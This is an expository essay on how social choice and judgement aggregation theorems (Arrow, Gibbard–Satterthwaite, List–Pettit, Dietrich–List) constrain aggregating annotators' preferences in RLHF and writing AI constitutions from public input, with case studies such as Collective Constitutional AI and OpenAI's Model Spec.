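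If everyone's preferences are single-peaked, majority voting is strategyproof as long as the ballots are also single-peaked. Suppose responses x, y and z are in increasing order of caution, and three annotators' honest rankings are xyz, yzx and zyx. The majority's choice is y. If the third annotator reports zxy instead, the majority preferences form a cycle, and a developer who resolves cycles in favour of the most cautious response will choose z. Kalai and Muller propose rejecting this ballot, since no honest voter would submit it. A developer can do that only if they know in advance the scale on which preferences are single-peaked.

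Busetto and Codognato (2009) pointed out in *Characterization of Domains Admitting Strategy-Proof and Non-Dictatorial Social Choice Functions* that the theorem also needs a finite list of outputs. On an infinite list, everyone may share a ranking with no best output, and any choice then violates unanimity. Their counterexample shows that a non-dictatorial Arrow-type ranking rule can exist without a corresponding strategyproof choice rule, but Arrow's impossibility, where it holds, still rules out non-dictatorial strategyproof choice. The full equivalence holds for finite menus, which are what developers have when they sample a finite number of responses.

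The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply when each user receives a personalised output and cares only about their own, because users are then indifferent between lists of outputs that differ only in what others receive. If every combination of outputs is available, giving each user their reported favourite is strategyproof, even where Arrow's conditions force a dictator.

### Drawing one annotator at random

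In 1977 Gibbard extended the impossibility to rules that choose by lottery. For these rules, strategyproofness means that no one can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking. If people may submit any ranking, a strategyproof rule must be a random mixture of rules that each either use one person's ballot or choose between two fixed outputs. For example, a developer could draw two responses at random and hold a majority vote between them. In the opening example, this rule would select z whenever it drew z and h, although everyone prefers both x and y to z.

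If the rule must also choose any output that everyone ranks first, only *random dictatorship* remains. The developer draws a person, with probabilities fixed in advance, and uses that person's favourite. If everyone is equally likely to be drawn, the rule picks x two-thirds of the time in the opening example and y one-third, and Ana can't gain by lying about x. The rule treats everyone equally and never selects a response that everyone ranks below another. Each response's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't determine these shares, so the developer has to ask people for their favourites.

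Random dictatorship ignores annotators' preferences below their first choice. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite, with utility 1, and all share the same second choice, with utility 0.9. Every other output has utility 0. Random dictatorship gives an average utility of 0.1, but the shared second choice would give 0.9. A maximal lottery would always choose the shared second choice, but maximal lotteries aren't strategyproof.

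*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses profiles of this kind to prove that, with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility, even with unlimited data. Rules that follow one person miss the shared second choice, and rules that choose between two fixed outputs do no better, because that choice could be any of many outputs.

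### A median of learned rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show how a labeler can manipulate methods that learn a separate linear reward for each person. Response a scores 0.5 on each of two features, and response b scores 0.75 on the first and zero on the second. One labeler values only the first feature and the other only the second. The developer chooses the response with the higher total reward:

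| First labeler's reported weights | Total for a | Total for b | Chosen | First labeler's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (honest) | 1.00 | 0.75 | a | 0.50 |
| 1 and −1 (false) | 0.50 | 0.75 | b | 0.75 |

The same lie can succeed against MaxMin-RLHF. In a more extreme case, one labeler eliminates almost all of the achievable welfare by pretending to care about a feature that nobody values.

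*Pessimistic Median of MLEs* first fits each labeler's weights by maximum likelihood and puts a margin of error around them. It then takes the median weight for each feature across labelers and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance over the medians that the margins of error allow.

The guarantee assumes that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently, anywhere within its range. The best policy then pushes each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending on the sign of the median weight. In effect, labelers take a majority vote on each feature, and with only two options an honest vote is best. Because the developer has to estimate the weights, a small incentive to misreport remains. Ignoring logarithms, the most a labeler can gain is proportional to

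κ√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

The assumption about features removes much of the original difficulty. In the example, it would require that a response exist that scores 0.75 on the first feature and 0.5 on the second, which both labelers would gladly accept. But real features often conflict, as detail and brevity do.

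I also doubt the claim that the method approaches the best average utility as labelers and comparisons increase. The proof requires the median weight to approach the average weight, and infers this by assuming that extreme weights are rare. That assumption isn't enough if opinions are skewed. Suppose 60 per cent of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so the feature should be as high as possible, but the median is −0.1, so the method makes it as low as possible, however many labelers there are. Another part of the bound on lost welfare is proportional to k√(d/n), so if the number of labelers doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep that part the same.

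### Voting on one pair at a time

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, from August 2026, also breaks the decision into two-way choices, but by assuming that the deployed system always chooses between two given responses. Let α be the difference between their feature vectors and θₙ the weights of person n, so that person n gains α·θₙ if the system chooses the first response instead of the second. A model with weights θ chooses the first with probability σ(α·θ), where σ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The model's *impact* is the average, over all the choices it faces, of

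α(σ(α·θ) − 1/2).

Multiplying this vector by θₙ gives person n's average gain compared with tossing a coin, so a single vector determines everyone's gain or loss. The achievable vectors fill a convex polytope, and everyone's preferences over them are linear. In this sense, aligning a model to people with linear utilities is a problem of linear social choice.

The paper proves that *voting by issues* is strategyproof. Under this rule, people vote on every pair of responses, an extra vote for a response never lowers its chance of being chosen, and a response with unanimous support always wins its pair. This works because each person's total gain is the sum of their gains from each pair, and an honest vote is best for each pair. Even majority voting qualifies, because the system never has to choose among three responses at once.

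This doesn't remove the original conflict. Suppose the three pairs from the medicine cycle come up equally often. The majority chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. The three feature differences sum to zero, so the impact is zero, and on average everyone does exactly as well as if the system had tossed a coin.

Random dictatorship is the version of voting by issues in which a response's chance equals its share of the vote. A single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the random draw, or come arbitrarily close. The cost depends on how divided people are. If 80 per cent prefer one response and everyone cares equally, always choosing it gives an average gain of 0.3 over a coin toss. Choosing it 80 per cent of the time gives 0.18, a loss of 40 per cent. The paper estimates the loss on four datasets, where the majority margin is the majority's share minus the minority's, averaged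 over choices:

| Dataset | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses (Community Alignment) | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

These figures depend on utilities fitted to people's choices, which are hard to compare between people. In theory, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable utility, for example when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite.

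*Algorithmic Impact* also proves that ordinary pooled RLHF approaches a random dictatorship, and so becomes strategyproof, if labelers answer without noise, each labeler's share of the labels is the same for every pair, and the same pairs appear in training and use. Ana could gain from false labels in the opening example because the developer there used the scores differently. In the paper's setting, a false label on x against h affects only the system's choices between those two, and makes them worse for Ana. In the example, the developer looked for the best response overall, so the label also affected whether x beat y. Chatbot training is more like the example, because it pushes the model towards high-scoring responses.

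When labels are noisy, labelers can manipulate pooled RLHF even in the paper's setting. A labeler who would honestly choose one response 73 per cent of the time does better by choosing it every time.

### Whether annotators do misreport

Neither paper provides evidence that real annotators misreport strategically. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that annotators might distort their answers to promote narratives they favour, but they offer this as motivation for their theory, not as an observation. *Algorithmic Impact* uses real choices but treats them as honest.

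Strategic answers would be hard to detect in such data. In the kidney dataset, people who saw the same question again changed their answer 6.9 per cent of the time, so a changed answer is weak evidence of strategic reporting. An annotator who exaggerates the same way each time a question is repeated would look just like a careful one.

To lie successfully, Ana also had to know how the developer would combine the labels and roughly how Ben and Cleo would rank the responses, and she had to care which response won. A paid annotator whose labels are a tiny part of a large dataset may have little reason to go to this trouble. An organised group voting publicly on how a chatbot should treat its cause has much more to gain and can coordinate its ballots.

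## Writing a constitution from many people's judgements

People can judge written principles instead of ranking outputs. A developer might ask citizens whether a chatbot should mention every risk of a medicine, or whether it should keep its answers short. The developer then collects the principles they accept in a *constitution*, a document that guides the model's training or behaviour. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly, because nobody ranks outputs. But the accepted principles can contradict each other, and *judgement aggregation*, the study of votes on logically connected statements, has its own impossibility theorems.

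### Three citizens and two principles

Let p be the principle that every answer about a medicine should list all its serious risks, and q the principle that every such answer should be under fifty words. Three citizens vote on p, on q, and on "p and q", which requires both:

| Citizen | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

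Each citizen is consistent, since Ben and Cleo each reject one of the principles and therefore reject the combination. But the majority accepts p and q separately while rejecting "p and q".

Legal scholars noticed the same pattern in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. If the judges vote like Ana, Ben and Cleo, the defendant loses when the court votes separately on the contract and the breach, but wins when it votes directly on liability.

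In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They agree they should if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different point, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet a majority affirms every point. Similarly, a developer who lets citizens vote only on general reasons and derives the rules from the results could adopt a rule that every citizen rejects.

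### From the paradox to a theorem

The statements up for a vote, together with their negations, form the *agenda*. List and Pettit consider any agenda that contains p, q, "p and q" and their negations, and look for a rule that turns the citizens' judgements into a collective set. The collective set must be consistent, it must include everything that follows from its members, and it must be complete, meaning that it contains each statement or its negation. They impose three conditions:

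- Under *universal domain*, citizens may hold any complete and consistent set of judgements.
- Under *anonymity*, it makes no difference who holds which set.
- Under *systematicity*, the verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and it depends on this in the same way for every statement.

No rule meets all these requirements. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the rule accepts a proposition depends only on how many citizens support it. If the number of citizens n is even, suppose half accept p and half reject it. Then p and its negation have equal support, so the rule must accept both or neither. If n is odd and at least three, suppose (n − 1)/2 citizens accept both p and q, one accepts only p, one accepts only q, and the rest accept neither. Now p, q and "not both" each have (n + 1)/2 supporters. If that is enough for acceptance, the rule accepts all three,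 which contradict each other. If it isn't, the rule must accept the three negations, and so reject p and q while accepting "p and q". The table above shows this case for n = 3.

Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, proved a closer counterpart of Arrow's theorem, in which every condition has a partner:

| Ranking alternatives | Judging statements |
|---|---|
| Complete and transitive social ranking | Complete and consistent collective judgements |
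| Weak Pareto | *Unanimity*: the group accepts whatever everyone accepts |
| IIA | *Independence*: the verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement |
| At least three alternatives | A strongly connected agenda |

If the agenda is *strongly connected* and the domain is universal, any rule that satisfies these conditions makes one person's judgements the collective judgements. Independence is weaker than systematicity because it allows different thresholds for different statements.

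An agenda is strongly connected if it is both minimally connected and path-connected. These conditions serve the same purpose as free triples and chains did earlier. An agenda is *minimally connected* if it has a contradiction that needs at least three statements, such as p, q and "not both", and if some minimal contradiction disappears when we negate an even number of its members. The second requirement excludes agendas such as p, q and "p if and only if q". On that agenda, a panel of three could accept every statement that an odd number of its members accept and never contradict itself, although gaining a supporter can then cause a statement to be rejected.

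An agenda is *path-connected* if a sequence of conditional inferences leads from any statement to any other. In each step, one statement implies the next, given some background statements that alone don't settle either of them.

The proof resembles Arrow's. Suppose the group accepts statement a whenever exactly the members of a subgroup G accept it, and a implies b given some background. Consider a profile in which everyone accepts the background, the members of G accept both a and b, and everyone else rejects both. The group accepts the background by unanimity and a because of G, so it must accept b to be consistent. G's support is therefore enough for b as well, by independence, and path-connectedness extends this to the whole agenda. Dietrich and List then use a three-statement contradiction to show that if two subgroups each have this power, so do the people who belong to both. Repeating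 this step leaves a single person with that power.

### Which lists of principles are affected

A majority vote on each principle always gives a consistent list if the principles have no logical links. For example, a group can accept both "be polite" and "cite sources", either one, or neither without contradiction. An odd number of voters avoids ties.

Exceptions and conditions create logical links between statements. Suppose citizens vote on three statements: advice about doses is medical advice, the chatbot should refer users to a doctor whenever it gives medical advice, and it should refer them to a doctor whenever it gives advice about doses. The first two imply the third, but majorities can accept the first two and reject the third. Dietrich and List use an example with the same structure, about whether carbon dioxide emissions will cause global warming.

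These agendas are minimally connected but not path-connected, so the Arrow-type theorem doesn't cover them. In the agenda with p, q and "p and q", we can reason from accepting one statement to rejecting another, but never from a rejection to an acceptance. This allows a rule that accepts a statement only if everyone accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation. The group then accepts "p and q" exactly when it accepts both p and q. The rule satisfies independence and unanimity and treats all citizens equally, but it violates systematicity, because accepting p requires every vote while rejecting it requires only one. With a thousand citizens, it would probably produce a very short constitution, since few statements would get unanimous support.

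The problem is worse for priority rules, the rules for which principle prevails when two conflict. Suppose the constitution must rank directness, caution and brevity. Each statement of the form "directness outranks caution" compares two alternatives, and a complete, consistent set of these judgements is a ranking. Dietrich and List show that the agenda of such statements is strongly connected whenever there are at least three items to rank, and they derive Arrow's theorem for strict rankings from their own theorem. So if citizens may hold any order of priority, an aggregation rule that satisfies independence and unanimity gives one citizen control over the whole order.

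The result changes if the constitution can leave some priorities open. Dietrich and List note that an agenda of partial orderings, in which some items remain unranked, is only minimally connected. A developer could therefore have the constitution rank one principle above another only if all citizens do. The resulting ordering is always transitive, but it leaves principles unranked wherever people disagree about their priority.

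Principles about what a chatbot must or may do, like plain statements of fact, can be linked tightly enough to make a dictator unavoidable. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, 2026) shows this for some agendas in which every statement contains at least one operator for necessity or possibility. The smallest case works like a conversation that cycles through four stages. Citizens judge four statements: that the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI in stages 1 and 2, in 2 and 3, in 3 and 4, and in 4 and 1. Anyone who accepts the first and third statements has to accept the other two. If Ana accepts all four, Ben only the first and Cleo only the third, the majority accepts the first and third but rejects the others. Nagai and Ono build their statements by applying the operators repeatedly to a single proposition, which few real constitutions do, so the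 result mainly shows that phrasing principles with "must" isn't enough to avoid the impossibility.

Majority judgements can also be consistent if citizens' views follow certain patterns. List and Pettit describe *unidimensional alignment*, in which we can line people up so that, for each statement, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority's judgements then match those of the person in the middle, like the annotator with the median weight, so they are consistent. This would happen if we could order citizens from permissive to restrictive and their views on every principle followed that order. The citizens in the first table can't be lined up this way.

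### Sampling people and issues

No citizen can judge every question that a constitution must settle. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models a population and a possibly infinite set of issues, each with N possible outcomes. Each person has a strict ranking of the outcomes for every issue, but the developer sees only a sample of these rankings. Each draw selects an issue, with important ones more likely, and then one random person's ranking for that issue. A mechanism uses the sample to choose a collective ranking for every issue at once. It must choose from a fixed list of candidates, such as the combinations of decisions that a language model can carry out.

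When each issue is a yes-or-no question, Qiu's majority mechanism picks the candidate that agrees with the most sampled judgements. If the list contains only consistent candidates, the result is consistent too. Applied to the nine judgements in the first table, however, the mechanism doesn't settle the matter:

| Candidate | Agreements, equal sampling | Twice as many samples for p and q | Twice as many for "p and q" |
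|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Accept only p | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Accept only q | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Accept neither | 4 | 6 | 6 |

How often the developer asks about each issue therefore determines whether the reasons or the conclusion prevail. The mechanism also violates independence, because the verdict on q depends on votes about other statements.

Qiu's positive result concerns sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's agreement with the sample is within ε of its agreement with the whole population if the number of sampled judgements is at least

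(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where c is a constant and V is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of issues on which the candidates can give every combination of answers. V is 2 for the agenda with p, q and "p and q", because the third answer follows from the other two, and 95 for a list of 95 unlinked principles. More flexible constitutions therefore need more data.

With three or more outcomes per issue, an impossibility appears. A mechanism of this kind can't have a dictator, because it never learns who gave which ranking, so Qiu asks whether three other conditions can hold with a probability that approaches one quickly as the sample grows:

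- *Probabilistic Pareto efficiency*: if two candidates differ only in how they rank two outcomes of one issue, and everyone agrees on those two, the mechanism doesn't choose the candidate that contradicts them.
- *Probabilistic IIA*: the collective order of two outcomes depends only on how many people prefer each to the other.
- *Probabilistic convergence*: if the population isn't evenly split over two outcomes, the mechanism settles on one order for them.

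Qiu proves by reduction to Arrow's theorem that no mechanism satisfies all three if every combination of rankings is a candidate. Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal groups, each with one shared ranking. No pair of outcomes can then tie, so by convergence the mechanism behaves like an ordinary social welfare function with the groups as voters.

The more interesting theorem allows a limited list of candidates. Qiu calls the order "u above v" *privileged* for an issue if, whenever a candidate ranks v above u, exchanging the two gives another candidate. The mechanism can then always move u up. If "u above v", "v above w" and "w above u" are all privileged for the same issue, that issue is *cyclically privileged*, and the three conditions are incompatible. Privileged orders are transitive, so such a cycle means that any two of the three outcomes can be exchanged in either direction.

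This resembles a free triple, but it applies to the output. Earlier theorems limited what people might prefer, while here people may prefer anything and only the collective decision is limited. Qiu's example is a jury that may not punish a small burglary more harshly than a large one. For the small burglary, moving a milder punishment up the ranking is always allowed, but moving a harsher one up sometimes isn't, so these constraints don't create a cycle. A developer could similarly require that the chatbot never treat a harmless question more strictly than a dangerous one. But the impossibility returns if there is even one unrelated issue with three freely ranked outcomes.

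Qiu describes cyclicity as both sufficient and necessary for impossibility, but his necessity result is limited. For each pattern of privileged orders without such a cycle, he constructs at least one list of candidates and one mechanism that satisfies the conditions. He leaves open whether other lists with the same pattern could still force an impossibility.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried out public constitution-writing. The project built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model revises and compares answers according to written principles, which greatly reduces the human labelling needed. About a thousand people took part through Polis, an online platform where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's.

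In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the researchers first removed statements that they couldn't turn into training principles. Polis had sorted participants into opinion groups according to their votes, and the researchers ranked the remaining statements by *group-aware consensus*, which is high only if all groups tend to agree. This protects a small group from being outvoted by a large one. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-ranked statements until they also had 95 ideas. Two people separately divided the statements into ideas and then resolved their differences. The lowest consensus score among the selected statements was 0.723.

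This procedure violates independence in two ways. First, statements compete for 95 places, so one can drop out because others become more popular. Second, a statement's score depends on how people are grouped, which depends on their votes on other statements. Polis multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement, so if 80 per cent of each of two equal groups accept a statement, it scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If votes on other statements rearranged the groups so that everyone in one and 60 per cent of the other accepted it, the score would fall to 0.60, even if nobody changed their vote on it. Replacing the 95 places with a fixed threshold would satisfy independence if each statement's score depended only on the votes on that statement.

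The procedure also gives up completeness, because when a statement fails, its negation doesn't enter the constitution. List and Pettit show that giving up completeness can ensure consistency if the threshold is high enough. With k statements, requiring support from more than (k − 1)/k of the voters is enough. If k statements contradict each other, every consistent voter rejects at least one, so the rejections add up to at least the number of voters. That can't happen if all k statements pass, because fewer than one voter in k rejects each of them.

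For 95 statements, the guarantee requires support above 98.9 per cent, far more than the project demanded, so a contradiction among fewer statements could have got through. Suppose seven principles can't all hold together, and each person in two opinion groups rejects exactly one of them, with the rejections spread evenly. Six-sevenths of each group then accept each principle, so every principle scores about 0.73 and passes. With two groups and consistent voters who judge everything, six principles that can't all hold together could not all pass. I think strict contradictions of this size are unlikely among broad statements about objectivity or accessibility, which are more likely to conflict in particular cases.

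The researchers' editing could remove contradictions, but it also gave them some of the power to decide what the constitution said. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the final document had 75 principles and overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. The public version emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and more often described behaviour to promote than behaviour to avoid. A model trained on it scored about as well on performance benchmarks as one trained on Anthropic's version and showed less bias. These results suggest public input needn't make a model worse, but they don't show whether participants would have approved the edited constitution.

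### Public input on an existing document

OpenAI started from an existing document, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the Spec. OpenAI found that participants largely agreed with the Spec, and changed it based on some of the disagreements.

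OpenAI decided which amendments to make in response to the survey, rather than deriving them from the answers by a fixed rule. This corresponds to what List and Pettit call the authority strategy, which keeps the collective judgements consistent by giving up anonymity. One editor with a view of the whole document can notice when a popular change would contradict another section, but that editor's judgement then counts for more than anyone else's. The existing text also has an advantage, since it remains in force wherever OpenAI makes no change. Broad agreement with a document that people have just compared with their own views is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than citizens choosing a constitution from several alternatives would be.

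OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec an evolving document and describes a process for modifying individual parts. When a constitution is amended part by part, earlier decisions can constrain later ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote by majority but may not contradict earlier decisions. If they vote on p and q first, they accept both and must then accept "p and q". If they vote on "p and q" first, they reject it, and after accepting p they must reject q. Whoever sets the order of amendments can therefore decide whether the chatbot has a word limit.

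### Drafts written by a language model

Language models can also draft the text that people are supposed to agree on. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, starts with each participant's written opinion on a question. A language model drafts several group statements, and another model predicts how each participant would rank them. The Schulze method, a voting rule that always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, combines the predicted rankings. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the machine repeats the process with their criticisms. In experiments with several thousand people in Britain, participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, and their views moved closer together.

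The machine returns to rankings, this time of whole texts. If every draft is consistent, the winner is too. Dietrich and List considered a similar step, treating entire sets of judgements as options. They noted that each person would have to rank all the possible sets instead of submitting one, and that the logical structure inside each set would be hidden. Arrow's theorem applies to the drafts if people may rank them in any order, and the Schulze method violates IIA. The drafting model also restricts the outcome under any voting rule, because a statement it never writes can't win. Predicted rankings add another risk, although participants see the result and can object.

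*Generative social choice*, which Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims to produce a slate of statements instead of one. It uses a language model to write new statements and to predict how strongly each person would agree with them. Suppose five statements must represent 100 people. The procedure looks for the statement that some group of 20 would support most strongly, assigns it to those 20, and repeats the search among the remaining 80. If the model's predictions and searches are accurate, there is no statement that 20 people would all support more strongly than any of them supports their assigned statement. In a trial in the United States, most participants felt well represented by a slate of five.

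Generative social choice protects minorities by giving up collective consistency. The slate can include both "always list every risk" and "never list every risk" if each has 20 supporters. This is a strength in a report on public opinion, but an editor turning the slate into a constitution still has to combine the statements or specify when each applies.

*Beyond Preferences* (January 2026) generated complete constitutions from people's values and the reasons they gave for their preferences. Participants preferred these constitutions on every dimension in the study to ones from an earlier method, which infers principles from recorded choices alone. But they showed little preference when they judged single principles from the two sources. *Beyond Preferences* concludes that how principles work together matters. If so, independence is the wrong condition to want, because it requires separate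 verdicts on parts that people value as a whole. Alternatively, each new principle might be slightly better, by too little to show up in single comparisons, and the small advantages might add up.

The method scores its final principles automatically, and stakeholders never see them before the selection. *Beyond Preferences* therefore recommends that developers treat the result as a candidate and check it with the people it is supposed to represent. A vote to accept or reject the whole text would avoid both Arrow's theorem and the paradox with p and q, since there would be only two options, but it would leave the content of the text to whoever drafted it.

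### Conflicts left for the model

Even a consistent constitution may not determine an answer. In the medicine question, principles of directness, caution and brevity could produce the same cycle among the three responses as the three annotators' rankings did, even if every citizen accepted all three principles. If the constitution doesn't set a priority among the principles, the model that applies it has to choose which takes priority.

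*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes a way to measure this discretion. It keeps the principles fixed and changes the *executor*, the procedure that turns their separate verdicts on a pair of responses into one choice. The executor can be a language model that reads the whole constitution and decides, which leaves the trade-offs implicit. Transparent executors include a majority vote among the principles, a rule that follows the applicable principle that best predicts people's recorded choices, and decision trees learned from the principles' votes.

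*Reconstruction accuracy* is the share of recorded human choices that an executor predicts correctly, and *inter-executor agreement* is the share of pairs on which two executors make the same choice. High accuracy doesn't guarantee high agreement. If two executors are each right on 80 per cent of pairs and are never wrong on the same pair, they agree on only 60 per cent. On the other 40 per cent, the same constitution gives different results depending on who or what applies it. Such disagreement shows how much the text leaves open, and doesn't mean that either executor misapplied it.

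A developer could ask the citizens to settle those cases. If they vote on a priority order for three or more principles, Arrow's theorem applies, and only a dictatorship satisfies its other conditions. They could instead vote on the right response in each case, but then they are ranking outputs again.
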